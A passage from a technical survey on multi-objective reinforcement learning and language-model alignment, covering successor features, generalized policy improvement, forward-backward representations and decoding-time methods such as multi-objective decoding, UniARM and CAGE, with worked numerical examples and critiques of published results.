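In the two-parameter example, the best compromises lie on a curve between the specialists. LLE-MORL in effect replaces part of that curve with a straight line. Suppose the base policy is (0.8, 0.2), the best point for equal weights, and retraining finds the exact optimum for a weight of 0.6 on $L_2$. At $\alpha = 1.5$, the weighted loss is 0.0002 above the best possible. At $\alpha = 5$, which corresponds to putting all the weight on $L_2$, the step overshoots and $L_2$ is 0.22 instead of zero.

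Xia and colleagues prove a similar result for policies. The error approaches zero as the step shrinks, and for long steps it grows with the square of the step length. The proof assumes that the base policy is on the Pareto front and that, near this policy, parameters and returns correspond one to one and change smoothly together. A base policy trained briefly with PPO meets the first assumption only approximately.

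The limit also appeared in the experiments, where Xia and colleagues gained little by doubling the range of $\alpha$ from 1.5 to 3 in each direction. Hypervolume rose from 7.37 to 7.40 on the Swimmer and from 2.43 to 2.47 on the two-objective Ant, and didn't change on the Hopper. The longer steps produced policies that either were off the front or repeated trade-offs that other base policies already covered.

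The map can also break. In one of their examples, retraining made a dominated policy jump to a different branch of solutions. The policies on the straight line between the two then had returns in two separate groups, one of them dominated. A user turning the dial would see the behaviour change gradually, then abruptly. The developer can find such a break by measuring the candidates in advance, and can then remove the bad stretch.

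The steps could in principle pass through unsupported points like policy D, because they follow a direction in parameter space rather than maximise a weighted sum. But the method uses weighted sums to choose the base policies, so the search may never start near an unsupported region, as Xia and colleagues acknowledge. The final fine-tuning also maximises a weighted sum, which can move a policy away from an unsupported point after the steps have found it.

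## Combining value estimates when the agent acts

A control agent can keep its specialists separate and combine their value estimates instead of averaging their parameters. At each step, it uses every specialist's value estimates to score the available actions under the user's current weights, then takes the action with the highest score.

### Pricing an action under new weights

*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) developed the method for agents whose reward changes while their environment stays the same. It assumes that the reward at each step is a weighted sum of known features, $r_t = \mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\phi}_t$. In one example, an agent makes several goods on a stable production line and sells them, and the weights are the goods' prices, which change often.

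The successor features of an action $a$ in state $s$ are the discounted totals of each feature that the agent can expect if it takes $a$ and then follows a policy $\pi$:

$$\boldsymbol{\psi}^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \boldsymbol{\phi}_t \,\middle|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a,\ \pi\right]$$

The weights don't change during a run, so they can move outside the expectation:

$$Q^{\pi}_{\mathbf{w}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, \mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\phi}_t\right] = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \boldsymbol{\phi}_t\right] = \mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\psi}^{\pi}(s,a)$$

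Learning $\boldsymbol{\psi}^{\pi}$ takes most of the computation and doesn't involve $\mathbf{w}$. Once the agent has learned $\boldsymbol{\psi}^{\pi}$, one dot product gives the value of any action under any weights. Standard value-learning algorithms can learn successor features because these obey the same recursion as an ordinary value, with features in place of rewards.

Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, point out that if the features are the rewards for each objective, successor features are the same thing as the vector of values in multi-objective reinforcement learning. (Envelope Q-learning also learns such vectors, but in a single network that takes the preference as an input.)

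### Choosing at every state

An agent with several stored policies could work out which one has the highest weighted return and follow it throughout. Generalized policy improvement instead compares the policies again at every state:

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a\ \max_i\ \mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\psi}^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

Suppose policy 1 specializes in the first objective and policy 2 in the second. In some state, they have the following successor features.

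| | Action a | Action b | Own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | (10, 0) | (6, 5) | a |
| Policy 2 | (3, 6) | (0, 10) | b |

Under equal weights, each policy's own choice is worth 5. Taking b and then following policy 1 is worth 5.5, the highest of the four values, so the combined rule takes b. Neither policy would do this alone, because policy 1 never takes b here and policy 2 would act differently afterwards. The combination is best for any weight on the first objective between 5/11 and 5/9 (about 0.45 to 0.56), so the user gets a third option without further training.

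If the estimates are exact, 5.5 is a minimum. The agent could secure it by following policy 1 from then on, and it departs from policy 1 later only when another option scores at least as well. By applying this argument at every step, Barreto and colleagues prove that the combined rule does at least as well as every stored policy, from every state. If the estimates can be wrong by up to $\epsilon$, the guarantee weakens to

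$$Q^{\pi}_{\mathbf{w}}(s,a) \geq \max_i Q^{\pi_i}_{\mathbf{w}}(s,a) - \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

A robot with continuous torques can't compare every possible action, but it can compare just those its stored policies propose. The guarantee still holds because the proof uses only those actions. In the example, the policies propose a and b, so the agent still finds the value of 5.5.

### When the new weights are far from the old ones

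Doing at least as well as the stored policies is little comfort if they are all bad for the new weights. Barreto and colleagues therefore also bound the loss compared with the best possible policy. If each stored policy is optimal for its own weights $\mathbf{w}_j$, the loss is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\phi_{\max}\min_j \lVert \mathbf{w}-\mathbf{w}_j\rVert + \epsilon\right)$$

where $\phi_{\max}$ is the length of the longest feature vector. The agent is safe near weights it has trained on, but the bound loosens quickly. With only the two specialists, equal weights are 0.71 away from each. If all rewards are non-negative, the bound is then twice the largest return the agent could possibly earn, so it says nothing at the setting users may want most. With stored policies at every 0.1 of the dial, no weighting is more than 0.07 from a trained one, and the bound falls to at most about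 a fifth of the largest possible return at equal weights.

The method does better in practice than this suggests. Barreto and colleagues trained a simulated arm to reach 4 targets and tested it on 8 others, where its performance improved during training. This test was favourable because the features were the distances to all 12 targets, so every stored policy also had estimates for the targets it hadn't trained on. In a navigation task whose rewards changed 250 times, the method earned more than twice as much reward on average as an older way of reusing past policies.

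### Which policies to store

If the stored policies include a best one for every weighting, the combined rule is optimal for every weighting. Researchers call such a set a convex coverage set. In the four-policy example from the section on weights, A, B and C form such a set, so D isn't needed.

Optimistic linear support builds this set one training run at a time. It starts with the weightings that count only one objective, then looks for improvements only at corner weights, where two stored policies tie for the best score. Between two corners, the best stored score changes linearly with the weight, while the best achievable score is a convex curve. The gap between them is therefore widest at one of the corners, so if no policy can improve on the stored ones at the corners, none can at any other weight.

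The algorithm decides which corner to try first by computing the largest improvement still possible given its previous runs. Here is the whole procedure on the four-policy example, where $w$ is again the weight on the first objective.

| Run | $w$ | Largest possible gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | unknown | C |
| 2 | 1 | unknown | A |
| 3 | 0.5 | 5 | B, a new policy |
| 4 | 0.364 | 1.09 | B and C tie, nothing new |
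| 5 | 0.667 | 1.00 | A and B tie, nothing new |

Before run 3, A and C each score 5 at equal weights. The earlier runs show that no policy earns more than 10 on either objective, so a new policy could score at most 10, a gain of 5. Runs 4 and 5 find no new policy, which proves that the set is complete. An operator who can tolerate a loss of 1.1 could skip both runs.

All of this assumes that each run finds the best policy for its weights. If every run comes within some margin of the best, the finished set does too.

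Alegre and colleagues combined optimistic linear support with generalized policy improvement, which can make it unnecessary to store a complete set of policies. In Deep Sea Treasure, the combined method reproduced every policy in the convex coverage set from only three stored policies. With a simulated arm and four objectives, it solved the problem after five runs, while competing methods had not matched it after 15. One competitor, which always trains on the weighting where the stored policies do worst, had a higher hypervolume for the first six runs. It later stopped improving, because the weighting with the lowest score may be one where no policy can do well.

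### Training with no reward at all

Successor features cover only features chosen before training. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) removes this restriction by having the agent learn how often each policy visits each state and action, instead of which features it accumulates. Let $M^{\pi}(s,a,s',a')$ be the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action $a'$ in state $s'$ if it starts with $a$ in $s$ and then follows $\pi$. Multiplying each of these numbers by the reward for $(s',a')$ and adding the results gives the value of taking $a$ in $s$ under $\pi$, for any reward function.

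A full table of visits for every policy would be far too large, so Touati and Ollivier approximate it with two networks, a forward one $F$ and a backward one $B$:

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s',a') \approx F(s,a,z)\cdot B(s',a')\,\rho(s',a'), \qquad \pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a F(s,a,z)\cdot z$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of the training data at each state-action pair, and $z$ is a vector, often with about 100 entries, that labels a policy. Training draws $z$ at random and uses only records of which states follow which actions. When the agent is given a reward $r$, it averages $r(s,a)B(s,a)$ over its stored data to get a label $z_r$. Substituting this average into the first formula gives $Q = F(s,a,z_r)\cdot z_r$, so the policy labelled $z_r$ always takes the action with the highest value under its own $Q$ and is therefore optimal.

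Steering then needs very little computation. The average is linear in the reward, so an operator can compute one label for each objective and mix them:

$$z_{\mathbf{w}} = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

Adding an objective means computing one more average.

The optimality result requires an exact factorisation. Touati and Ollivier show that one exists if the vectors have enough entries. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that the vectors need at least one entry for every state-action pair. A grid of 110 cells with four moves would need 440 entries, and a robot with continuous joint angles would need infinitely many. With fewer entries, the agent treats any reward uncorrelated with $B$ as zero, as Touati and Ollivier acknowledge.

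### Searching a reward-free agent for a front

Azmani, Nowé and Rădulescu (2026), in *From Reward-Free Pretraining to Pareto Fronts*, a workshop study, asked whether an agent trained this way already contains the policies that make up a Pareto front. They left the trained networks unchanged and searched over labels in four steps:

1. Collect candidate labels by applying $B$ to states the agent has visited, sometimes with random vectors added.
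2. For each of many preference vectors, run the candidates for a few episodes and pick the one with the highest weighted return.
3. Run the chosen policy for more episodes and record its return vector.
4. Discard the dominated return vectors.

They trained one agent on Deep Sea Treasure for a million steps, then searched its policies on three versions of the task. The concave and convex versions share a map but give the treasures different values, which bends the Pareto front inwards or outwards. The mirrored version flips the map, giving a layout the agent hasn't trained on. The table shows the share of the known front that the search found, averaged over five random seeds.

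| Version | 41 preferences | 121 preferences | Complete fronts with 121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concave | 84% ± 12 | 94% ± 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Convex | 100% | 100% | 5 of 5 |
| Mirrored | 82% ± 10 | 98% ± 4 | 4 of 5 |

These are the better results from two ways of collecting candidates. Someone without a known front couldn't use this measure to tell which was better, but they could run both and pool the results.

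Azmani and colleagues take the concave result as evidence that the search isn't limited to supported points. But on a front that curves inwards, a weighted sum of accurately measured returns picks only the two ends. Some searches presumably returned the treasures in between because they lacked the better candidates or estimated their returns inaccurately from a few trial episodes. If so, no weight reliably selects those policies. An operator can still store each label beside its measured returns and choose from that list directly, even for unsupported points.

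Azmani and colleagues also trained an agent on the six-nutrient tree from the envelope Q-learning tests and searched for the Pareto front of two nutrients at a time. With one seed, they found all 7 points for protein and carbohydrates, all 5 for minerals and water, and 8 of 10 for fats and vitamins. This shows that objectives can be chosen after training, but the task is too small to show that the search is efficient. Trying each of the tree's 64 leaves once takes only 64 episodes, and the search used 3,050 for its final measurements alone.

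The results on robots are much less encouraging. Chen, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, trained the standard forward-backward method on simulated robots with two to five objectives. Across 500 preference vectors, it almost never matched a version they had adapted to use the objectives during training. They didn't search over labels as Azmani and colleagues did, and such a search might have found some of the missing behaviour.

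Much of the failure seems to come from how training draws labels. With two objectives, every label a user can request lies in one plane. A random vector with 100 entries has on average 2 per cent of its squared length in that plane, so most of the training goes into rewards nobody will request. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) argues more generally that developers who know which rewards are likely should learn features for those rewards.

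Chen and colleagues compute each training label from a small batch of recorded rewards under a random preference. The labels stay near the plane, but sampling noise keeps them varied. The researchers also train the value estimates on the observed rewards. An agent that learned two objectives on the Hopper this way could handle versions with three and four without retraining, which the standard method couldn't do. However, developers need to know at least some of the objectives before training starts.

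### Rewards that don't add up

Suppose a robot's features are speed and energy use, and its user wants it to go faster, but only up to two metres per second. No weighted sum of the two features can express this preference. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that some guarantees still hold when the features can't express the reward exactly, though they must weaken as the mismatch grows. The forward-backward method is in principle better suited to such preferences, because its reward can be any function of the state and action.

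Neither method can handle a user who cares about the totals in a non-linear way. Suppose a user wants the lower of the two totals to be as high as possible. In the worked state, b followed by policy 1 gives (6, 5), whose lower total, 5, is the highest available. But if the agent has already collected (0, 8), then without discounting b brings the totals to (6, 13) and a brings them to (10, 8), so the agent should take a. Successor features cover only future rewards, so the agent can't tell the two situations apart unless its state includes the running totals. A weighted sum avoids this problem because past rewards add the same amount to every option.

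Some non-linear goals also require choosing actions at random, as the Chebyshev rule on averages did. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) describes a case where exact forward and backward networks exist but the method still misses the best policy, which is random. The paper proposes a variant that covers such policies.

### Errors in the estimates

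Like the envelope rule, generalized policy improvement tends to select overestimates. Suppose that, in the state from the worked example, the agent wrongly values action a followed by policy 2 at (6, 6) instead of (3, 6). Under equal weights that scores 6, so the agent takes a. No stored policy can then earn more than 5. With exact values, storing another policy never lowers the guarantee, but with noisy estimates it adds another chance of such a mistake.

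The worst-case loss is large for long tasks. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor $2/(1-\gamma)$ is 200, so an error of 0.1 could reduce the return by up to 20 in a task where returns can't exceed 100. Azmani and colleagues choose between policies by running the candidates and measuring their returns, instead of relying on the estimates. This takes no retraining but requires many episodes, which may be hard to justify on a physical robot.

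Forward-backward training has an extra source of error, because the policies depend on $F$ and $F$ has to predict what those policies do. Zheng and colleagues show that the usual proof of convergence fails for this reason. Even when they trained the method on a problem with only three states and three actions, its predictions were still slightly wrong after 100,000 updates, with errors of about 0.04 for the visit ratios.

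Their remedy is to learn the visits for one fixed policy, the one that collected the data, and use them to choose the best action under the new reward. This amounts to generalized policy improvement with a single stored policy. It converged almost exactly on the small problem, and its average score was higher than the original method's in eight of ten benchmark domains. The gain was largest on a four-legged robot (645 against 246), but it scored slightly lower on a two-legged walker (379 against 400). Because it improves on the recorded behaviour only once, its policies can fall short when a task needs several rounds of improvement.

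## Combining token probabilities during generation

Specialist language models can also stay separate. Before each token is generated, every specialist assigns a probability to each token in the vocabulary, and a decoding rule combines these probabilities according to the user's weights. (Some game-playing agents mix action probabilities in a similar way.) *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) derives one such rule, multi-objective decoding, from the penalty that keeps a fine-tuned model close to its reference model.

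### Why the rule multiplies probabilities

Suppose a developer trains specialist $i$ on reward $R_i$ with a Kullback-Leibler penalty of strength $\beta$. If training succeeds completely, the specialist's probability for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has the exponential form already given for penalised policies:

$$\pi_i(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_i(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R_i(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

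where $Z_i(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $R_i = \beta\log(\pi_i/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z_i$. The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so the specialist and the reference model together show how much more the reward favours one answer than another. Nobody needs the reward model any more.

The best policy for the weighted reward $\sum_i w_i R_i$ has the same form. Substituting the expression for each $R_i$ gives

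$$\pi_{\mathbf{w}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\prod_i\left(\frac{\pi_i(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{w_i} = \prod_i \pi_i(y \mid x)^{w_i}$$

The reference model's probabilities cancel because the weights sum to one, leaving a weighted geometric mean of the specialists' probabilities. A program computes this mean by taking the weighted average of their log-probabilities.

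A choice between three tokens shows how this differs from an ordinary average. Both specialists have equal weight.

| Token | Specialist 1 | Specialist 2 | Geometric mean, rescaled | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

Tossing a coin to choose between the specialists gives the arithmetic mean, which favours A and C, whereas the geometric mean favours B. If the reference model gives the three tokens equal probability and $\beta = 1$, the specialists' implied rewards for A, B and C are (1.79, 1.10, 0) and (0, 1.10, 1.79), up to a constant. B is the best compromise because its average reward is 1.10, compared with 0.90 for A and C, but the arithmetic mean ranks it last.

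The geometric mean also lets a single specialist nearly rule out a token by giving it a very low probability. If specialist 2 lowers A's probability from 0.1 to 0.001 and moves the difference to C, A's share of the geometric mean falls from 31 to 4 per cent, while its share of the arithmetic mean is still 30 per cent. This is useful when specialist 2 was trained to avoid harm, but it also means that an error in a very small probability can have a large effect.

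Shi and colleagues always take the highest-scoring token, so, as in earlier sections, some changes to the weights leave the choice unchanged. With $w$ as the weight on specialist 1, the rule picks C below 0.387, B from there up to 0.613, and A above that. If tokens were sampled from the mixture instead, their probabilities would change smoothly with $w$.

### From whole answers to single tokens

The derivation applies to complete answers. Nobody can compute the product for every possible answer, so the decoding rule computes it one token at a time, which can change the result.

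Suppose an answer has two tokens, and both specialists give the first token a probability of 0.45 for P and 0.55 for Q. After P, both are certain of the same second token. After Q, specialist 1 splits its probability 0.9 to 0.1 between two continuations, and specialist 2 splits it 0.1 to 0.9. At equal weights, the answer that starts with P scores 0.45. Each answer that starts with Q scores only $0.55 \times 0.3 = 0.165$, because each continuation is poor for one of the objectives. The exact mixture therefore gives P a probability of 58 per cent. The token-by-token rule compares only the first-token probabilities, 0.45 and 0.55, and picks Q.

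The exact probability of a token is its local geometric mean multiplied by a factor that measures how similar the specialists' continuations are after it. The factor is 1 when the specialists assign identical probabilities to the continuations and smaller otherwise. Decoding one token at a time omits this factor, so the approximation is worst when an early word commits the answer to a direction in which the objectives conflict.

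Shi and colleagues also prove that the answer with the highest product is the one to which the reference model assigns the highest probability among all answers whose weighted reward reaches some threshold, which the user can't choose. Finding that answer would again require a search over complete answers. Their algorithm can track several partial answers at once, but in the experiments it kept only one, and they acknowledge that working token by token may reduce performance.

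### What the specialists have to preserve

The rule requires specialists that share a vocabulary, a reference model and a penalty strength. If one specialist was trained with $\beta = 0.1$ and another with $\beta = 0.2$, equal exponents give the first one's reward twice the weight of the second's. The architectures can differ, because the rule uses only the models' outputs.

The penalty is essential. Shi and colleagues give an example with four answers and no penalty. The first answer has rewards of (1, −1) and the second (−1, 1). The other two have rewards of (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0), in either order. Without a penalty, each specialist puts all its probability on the answer with the highest reward for its own objective. The specialists are therefore the same whichever of the last two answers is the good compromise, so no method that uses only the specialists can find it. A Kullback-Leibler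 penalty prevents this because it keeps every probability above zero, and the small probabilities that remain still rank the answers.

Other penalties with this property give other averages. With the forward Kullback-Leibler divergence, which swaps the two models in the formula, the rule becomes a weighted harmonic mean. It favours compromise even more strongly, giving B 47 per cent in the three-token example. Shi and colleagues prove that with penalties that lack the property, such as the total variation distance, any method based only on the specialists can be arbitrarily far from the best policy.

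Real specialists never reach their optimum exactly. If each one's log-probability for any answer is within $L$ of the ideal, and no specialist (real or ideal) diverges from the reference model by more than $C$, then the mixture diverges from the ideal mixture by at most $2e^{C}L$. This bound is useful only for short answers. An error of 0.02 per token adds up to $L = 4$ over 200 tokens, and with $C = 1$ the bound is then about 22, so the mixture could still be very different from the ideal one.

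### A compromise that parameter averages miss

Shi and colleagues also prove, with a network small enough to check by hand, that the best policy for a weighted reward is not always one of the parameter averages that rewarded soups produces.

The network chooses among three answers, and each of three objectives gives a reward of 1 to its own answer and 0 to the others. The reference model is uniform and $\beta = 1$. Each specialist uses its own neuron with two weights in sequence, both equal to 1, and the neuron's output raises the score of that specialist's answer. Averaging the specialists' weights with shares $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \lambda_3$ shrinks both weights of neuron $i$ to $\lambda_i$. Since the signal passes through both, the answers' scores become $\lambda_1^2, \lambda_2^2, \lambda_3^2$.

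For preference weights of (0, 1/3, 2/3), the best policy has scores of $t$, $t + 1/3$ and $t + 2/3$ for any $t$, because adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change the policy. To produce these scores by averaging the specialists, their shares in the average would have to be the square roots of the scores. Shares must add up to 1, but the square roots add up to 1.39 even at $t = 0$, so no average gives the best policy. Using the preference weights as shares gives the three answers probabilities of 27, 30 and 42 per cent, which are closer to the reference model than the optimal 23, 32 and 45 per cent. Combining the specialists' log-probabilities gives the optimum exactly.

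The proof shows that averaging parameters has no general guarantee. Its specialists each use a different neuron, which fine-tuned copies of a pre-trained model normally don't, so it doesn't show how much performance a large model would lose. If the specialists differ only in a final linear layer, averaging their parameters is the same as averaging their log-probabilities.

A second test used two specialists built on T5-Large, a Google language model. Shi and colleagues flipped the signs of two sets of attention parameters in the last two layers of one specialist. The flips cancel out, so the specialist's outputs stay the same. Parameter averaging did about as well as multi-objective decoding before the change and noticeably worse after it.

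### What the experiments found

The main tests used Llama 2 7B with one specialist for each reward. On Reddit summaries, multi-objective decoding generally produced better trade-offs than parameter averaging and than a separate training run for each weighting. On assistant prompts, it beat parameter averaging for every pair among helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, but it did worse than separate training for harmlessness and humour. In theory, separate training cannot do better if the specialists are perfect, decoding is exact, and the reward includes the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The comparison measured only the rewards, so the separately trained models may have scored higher by moving further from the reference model. Alternatively, approximations may have reduced the reward that decoding achieved.

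Shi and colleagues report that their method achieved a 12.8 per cent higher overall reward than parameter averaging when all three objectives were weighted equally. The last column of the table below is the unweighted mean of the three scores.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness specialist | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 | 0.11 |
| Harmlessness specialist | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
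| Humour specialist | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 | 0.66 |
| Parameter average | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Multi-objective decoding | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

The percentage compares 0.44 with 0.39, on scales whose zero points are arbitrary. Neither mixture dominates the other, since the parameter average is more helpful and the decoding rule does better on the other two objectives. Parameter averaging had the higher weighted score in three of the ten mixed weightings, and all three put at least 0.4 of the weight on helpfulness.

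Two of the specialists have a higher mean score than either mixture. A user who weighted the rewards equally would get the highest mean from the humour specialist alone, even though it answered a question about two-factor authentication by asking what the user meant by it. This doesn't contradict the theory, because the rule maximises reward minus a penalty for distance from the reference model, and a mixture may stay closer to that model. But Shi and colleagues couldn't measure that distance, since a rule that always takes the top token isn't a policy one can sample from. The scores alone therefore don't show that mixing with equal weights produced the best policy for those weights.

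They also stopped some specialists' training early to see how much imperfection matters. Under all four penalties tested, the equal mixture beat parameter averaging on the mean of five quality scores. It beat the best single specialist under two of the penalties.

The most ambitious test combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter chat models. The three models were trained in different ways, so the derivation covers them only if ordinary fine-tuning is assumed to maximise a hidden reward. With weights of 0.75 on the coding model and 0.1 and 0.15 on the others, the mixture did better than the coding model at everything tested. Coding rose from 41.7 to 45.1, mathematics rose from 33 to 44, and a toxicity score fell from 5 to 0.6. With nearly equal weights, the coding score dropped to 22, below those of all three original models. The weights clearly affected performance,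 but nobody could have predicted these results from the weights alone.

### Guiding one frozen model

Multi-objective decoding requires a full specialist model for every objective, which takes a lot of compute if the model is large. The alternative is to leave the large model unchanged and train a smaller model to guide it.

An ordinary reward model is a poor guide because it learned to score complete answers. Its scores for half-finished ones are unreliable, and finishing the answer for every candidate token would take far too long. An autoregressive reward model avoids the problem by being a language model itself. Its reward for an answer is the sum of its log-probabilities for the tokens:

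$$r_\theta(x,y) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The developer trains it on pairs of answers, adjusting $\theta$ until the preferred answer in each pair has the higher total. Each token then has its own share of the reward, and the guided model's next-token probabilities are

$$\tilde\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\prod_i \pi_{\theta_i}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{w_i/\beta}$$

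This is the same kind of product as before, with the same token-by-token approximation. The frozen base model no longer cancels, so there are two settings. The weights divide influence between the objectives, and $\beta$ sets their combined influence. Suppose the two specialists from the three-token example now serve as reward models with equal weights, and the base model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A is still the most likely token when $\beta = 1$, at 47 per cent, but B overtakes it when $\beta = 0.2$, at 54 per cent.

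The formula above describes GenARM, which trains one reward model per objective and runs all of them. PARM, also from 2025, trains a single reward model whose adapter has one part shared by all users and another that depends on the preference vector. In *UniARM*, Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) argue that the two parts interfere with each other because each has to extract its own features from the text and neither separates them cleanly.

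In their design, only the shared part reads the text. The developer writes a short description of each objective, turns the descriptions into vectors, and averages these under the user's weights. A small network converts the average into a scale $\boldsymbol{\gamma}$ and a shift $\boldsymbol{\eta}$, which adjust the shared features $\mathbf{h}'$ one by one:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}} = (1 + \boldsymbol{\gamma}) \odot \mathbf{h}' + \boldsymbol{\eta}$$

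Each training step draws a random preference vector and adds up the losses for the separate objectives under that vector, plus a loss for picking the answer with the higher overall weighted score.

In a test of the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness with the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model, UniARM reached a hypervolume of 129.2, compared with 109.0 for PARM, 97.7 for GenARM, 88.7 for multi-objective decoding and 68.5 for parameter averaging. Without the overall loss it reached 123.5, so most of the gain over PARM came from the new adapter. With only the scale and shift, and no adapter on the shared features, it fell to 99.5. These results support the design, but they are weaker evidence for the explanation behind it, because they measure hypervolume and not whether features interfere.

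Xie and colleagues also report the mean inner product, which is the weighted reward averaged over the tested preferences. It rose from 2.75 to 3.58, which they take as evidence that answers follow the preferences more closely. However, an agent that ignores the weights can also score well on this average.

A small reward model can guide a much larger base model. When the same 7-billion-parameter reward models guided a 65-billion-parameter Alpaca model, UniARM still scored higher than PARM (131.8 against 120.9). With three assistant objectives and a 13-billion-parameter base model, UniARM led by about 5 per cent.

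### Treating the objectives as players in a game

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, argue that adding the rewards together hides conflicts between them. They borrow a model from economics in which several clients each pay one contractor to favour their interests. The contractor is the frozen language model, and each objective is a client with a payment $y^j$ for each candidate token.

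The language model responds to the total payment $Y$ by choosing tokens with probability proportional to $\pi_0\exp(Y/\tau)$, where $\pi_0$ is its original distribution and $\tau$ sets how strongly it sticks to that distribution. Each objective then chooses the payments that maximise its reward minus what it pays:

$$\max_{y^j}\ \sum_a \pi(a)\,\bigl(w^j q^j(a) - y^j(a)\bigr), \qquad 0 \leq y^j(a) \leq w^j q^j(a)$$

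Here $q^j(a)$ is the reward that objective $j$'s reward model gives token $a$. The CAGE algorithm considers the 50 most likely tokens. It recalculates each objective's best payments while holding the other objectives' payments fixed, and repeats until the payments converge.

This changes less than the objection implies because, according to Chen and colleagues, the resulting policy still maximises the user's weighted reward, minus two penalties. The first is the usual divergence from the original model, multiplied by the number of objectives. The second grows when any token's probability falls far below its original value. It arises because payments can't be negative, so an objective can discourage one token only by paying for the others.

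In the three-token example, with the rewards given earlier, equal weights, a uniform base model and $\tau = 0.05$, adding the weighted rewards gives B a probability of 97 per cent, while solving for the payments gives it 44 per cent. The formula with the two penalties gives 41 per cent, so it seems only approximately right here. The game mainly keeps the model closer to its original distribution.

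The reported gains are nonetheless large. Both teams used Alpaca 7B and prompts from the same safety dataset, so they should rank the older methods similarly. Hypervolumes are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Hypervolume in Xie and colleagues' test | Hypervolume in Chen and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-objective decoding | 88.7 | 114.1 |
| GenARM | 97.7 | 110.7 |
| PARM | 109.0 | 102.6 |
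| The team's own method | 129.2 (UniARM) | 261.3 (CAGE) |

The order of the three older methods is reversed. Chen and colleagues also describe multi-objective decoding as combining models in parameter space, which is what rewarded soups does, so it isn't clear which method they measured in their first row. They report that CAGE improves hypervolume by more than 200 per cent, but by their figures the improvement is 129 per cent over the best competing method and 155 per cent over the worst.

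In a fairer test of the game itself, both methods used a single reward model of PARM's design, and the hypervolume was 176.6 with the game and 102.6 without it. On three assistant objectives, CAGE's advantage over GenARM almost vanished (7.26 against 7.17). CAGE may well be a better decoding rule for some pairs of objectives, but it can't be ranked against UniARM until someone runs both in the same set-up.

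### Worst cases and fixed priorities

Other methods don't assume that every objective should be open to trade. Robust multi-objective decoding, which Son and colleagues proposed in 2025, optimises for the worst case instead of a chosen weighting. In the three-token example, a worst-case rule would pick B, because the lower of B's two rewards is 1.10, while the lower reward for both A and C is zero. This rule suits an operator who doesn't know what users want, but it doesn't let users adjust the trade-off themselves.

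Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025), in *ProSocialAlign*, first make the model safer, then let users trade off only the other objectives. They fine-tune a copy of the base model on harmful answers, find the parameters that changed most, and subtract a multiple of those changes from the original model. A single reward model with PARM's design then guides the corrected model, using weights the user chooses for sensitivity, empathy, a non-judgemental tone, truthfulness and helpfulness.

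They argue that no weighted sum can enforce a strict priority, which is correct because no weight selects policy D. But their first stage isn't a strict constraint either, because subtracting parameters makes harmful text less likely without ruling it out. The design does ensure that no setting of the five weights can undo the correction to the base model's parameters.

### The same product for images

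Image generators called diffusion models start from random noise and remove it in many small steps, each drawn from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. A weighted product of Gaussians is also Gaussian, and *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and Zou, 2026) gives its variance and mean as $1/\sigma_{\mathbf{w}}^2 = \sum_i w_i/\sigma_i^2$ and $\mu_{\mathbf{w}} = \sigma_{\mathbf{w}}^2\sum_i w_i\mu_i/\sigma_i^2$. Zhang, Wang and Zou claim that this introduces no approximation error. The claim holds for their objective, which rewards each step by how much it improves the expected result if the pre-trained model finishes the image. Maximising that objective isn't the same as maximising the reward of images from the combined model, so the gap between steps and whole outputs remains. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, with equal weights on matching the prompt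 and looking good, the method scored 0.61 for matching the prompt and 0.26 for looking good, compared with 0.38 and 0.04 for parameter averaging. It took 10.14 seconds per image instead of 5.08, because two models had to run at every step.

### Memory and computing time

Every method in this section pays for its flexibility while it generates text. With $k$ objectives, the requirements are as follows.

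| Method | Networks to train | Networks to run for each token |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | $k$ specialists | 1 |
| Multi-objective decoding | $k$ specialists | $k$ |
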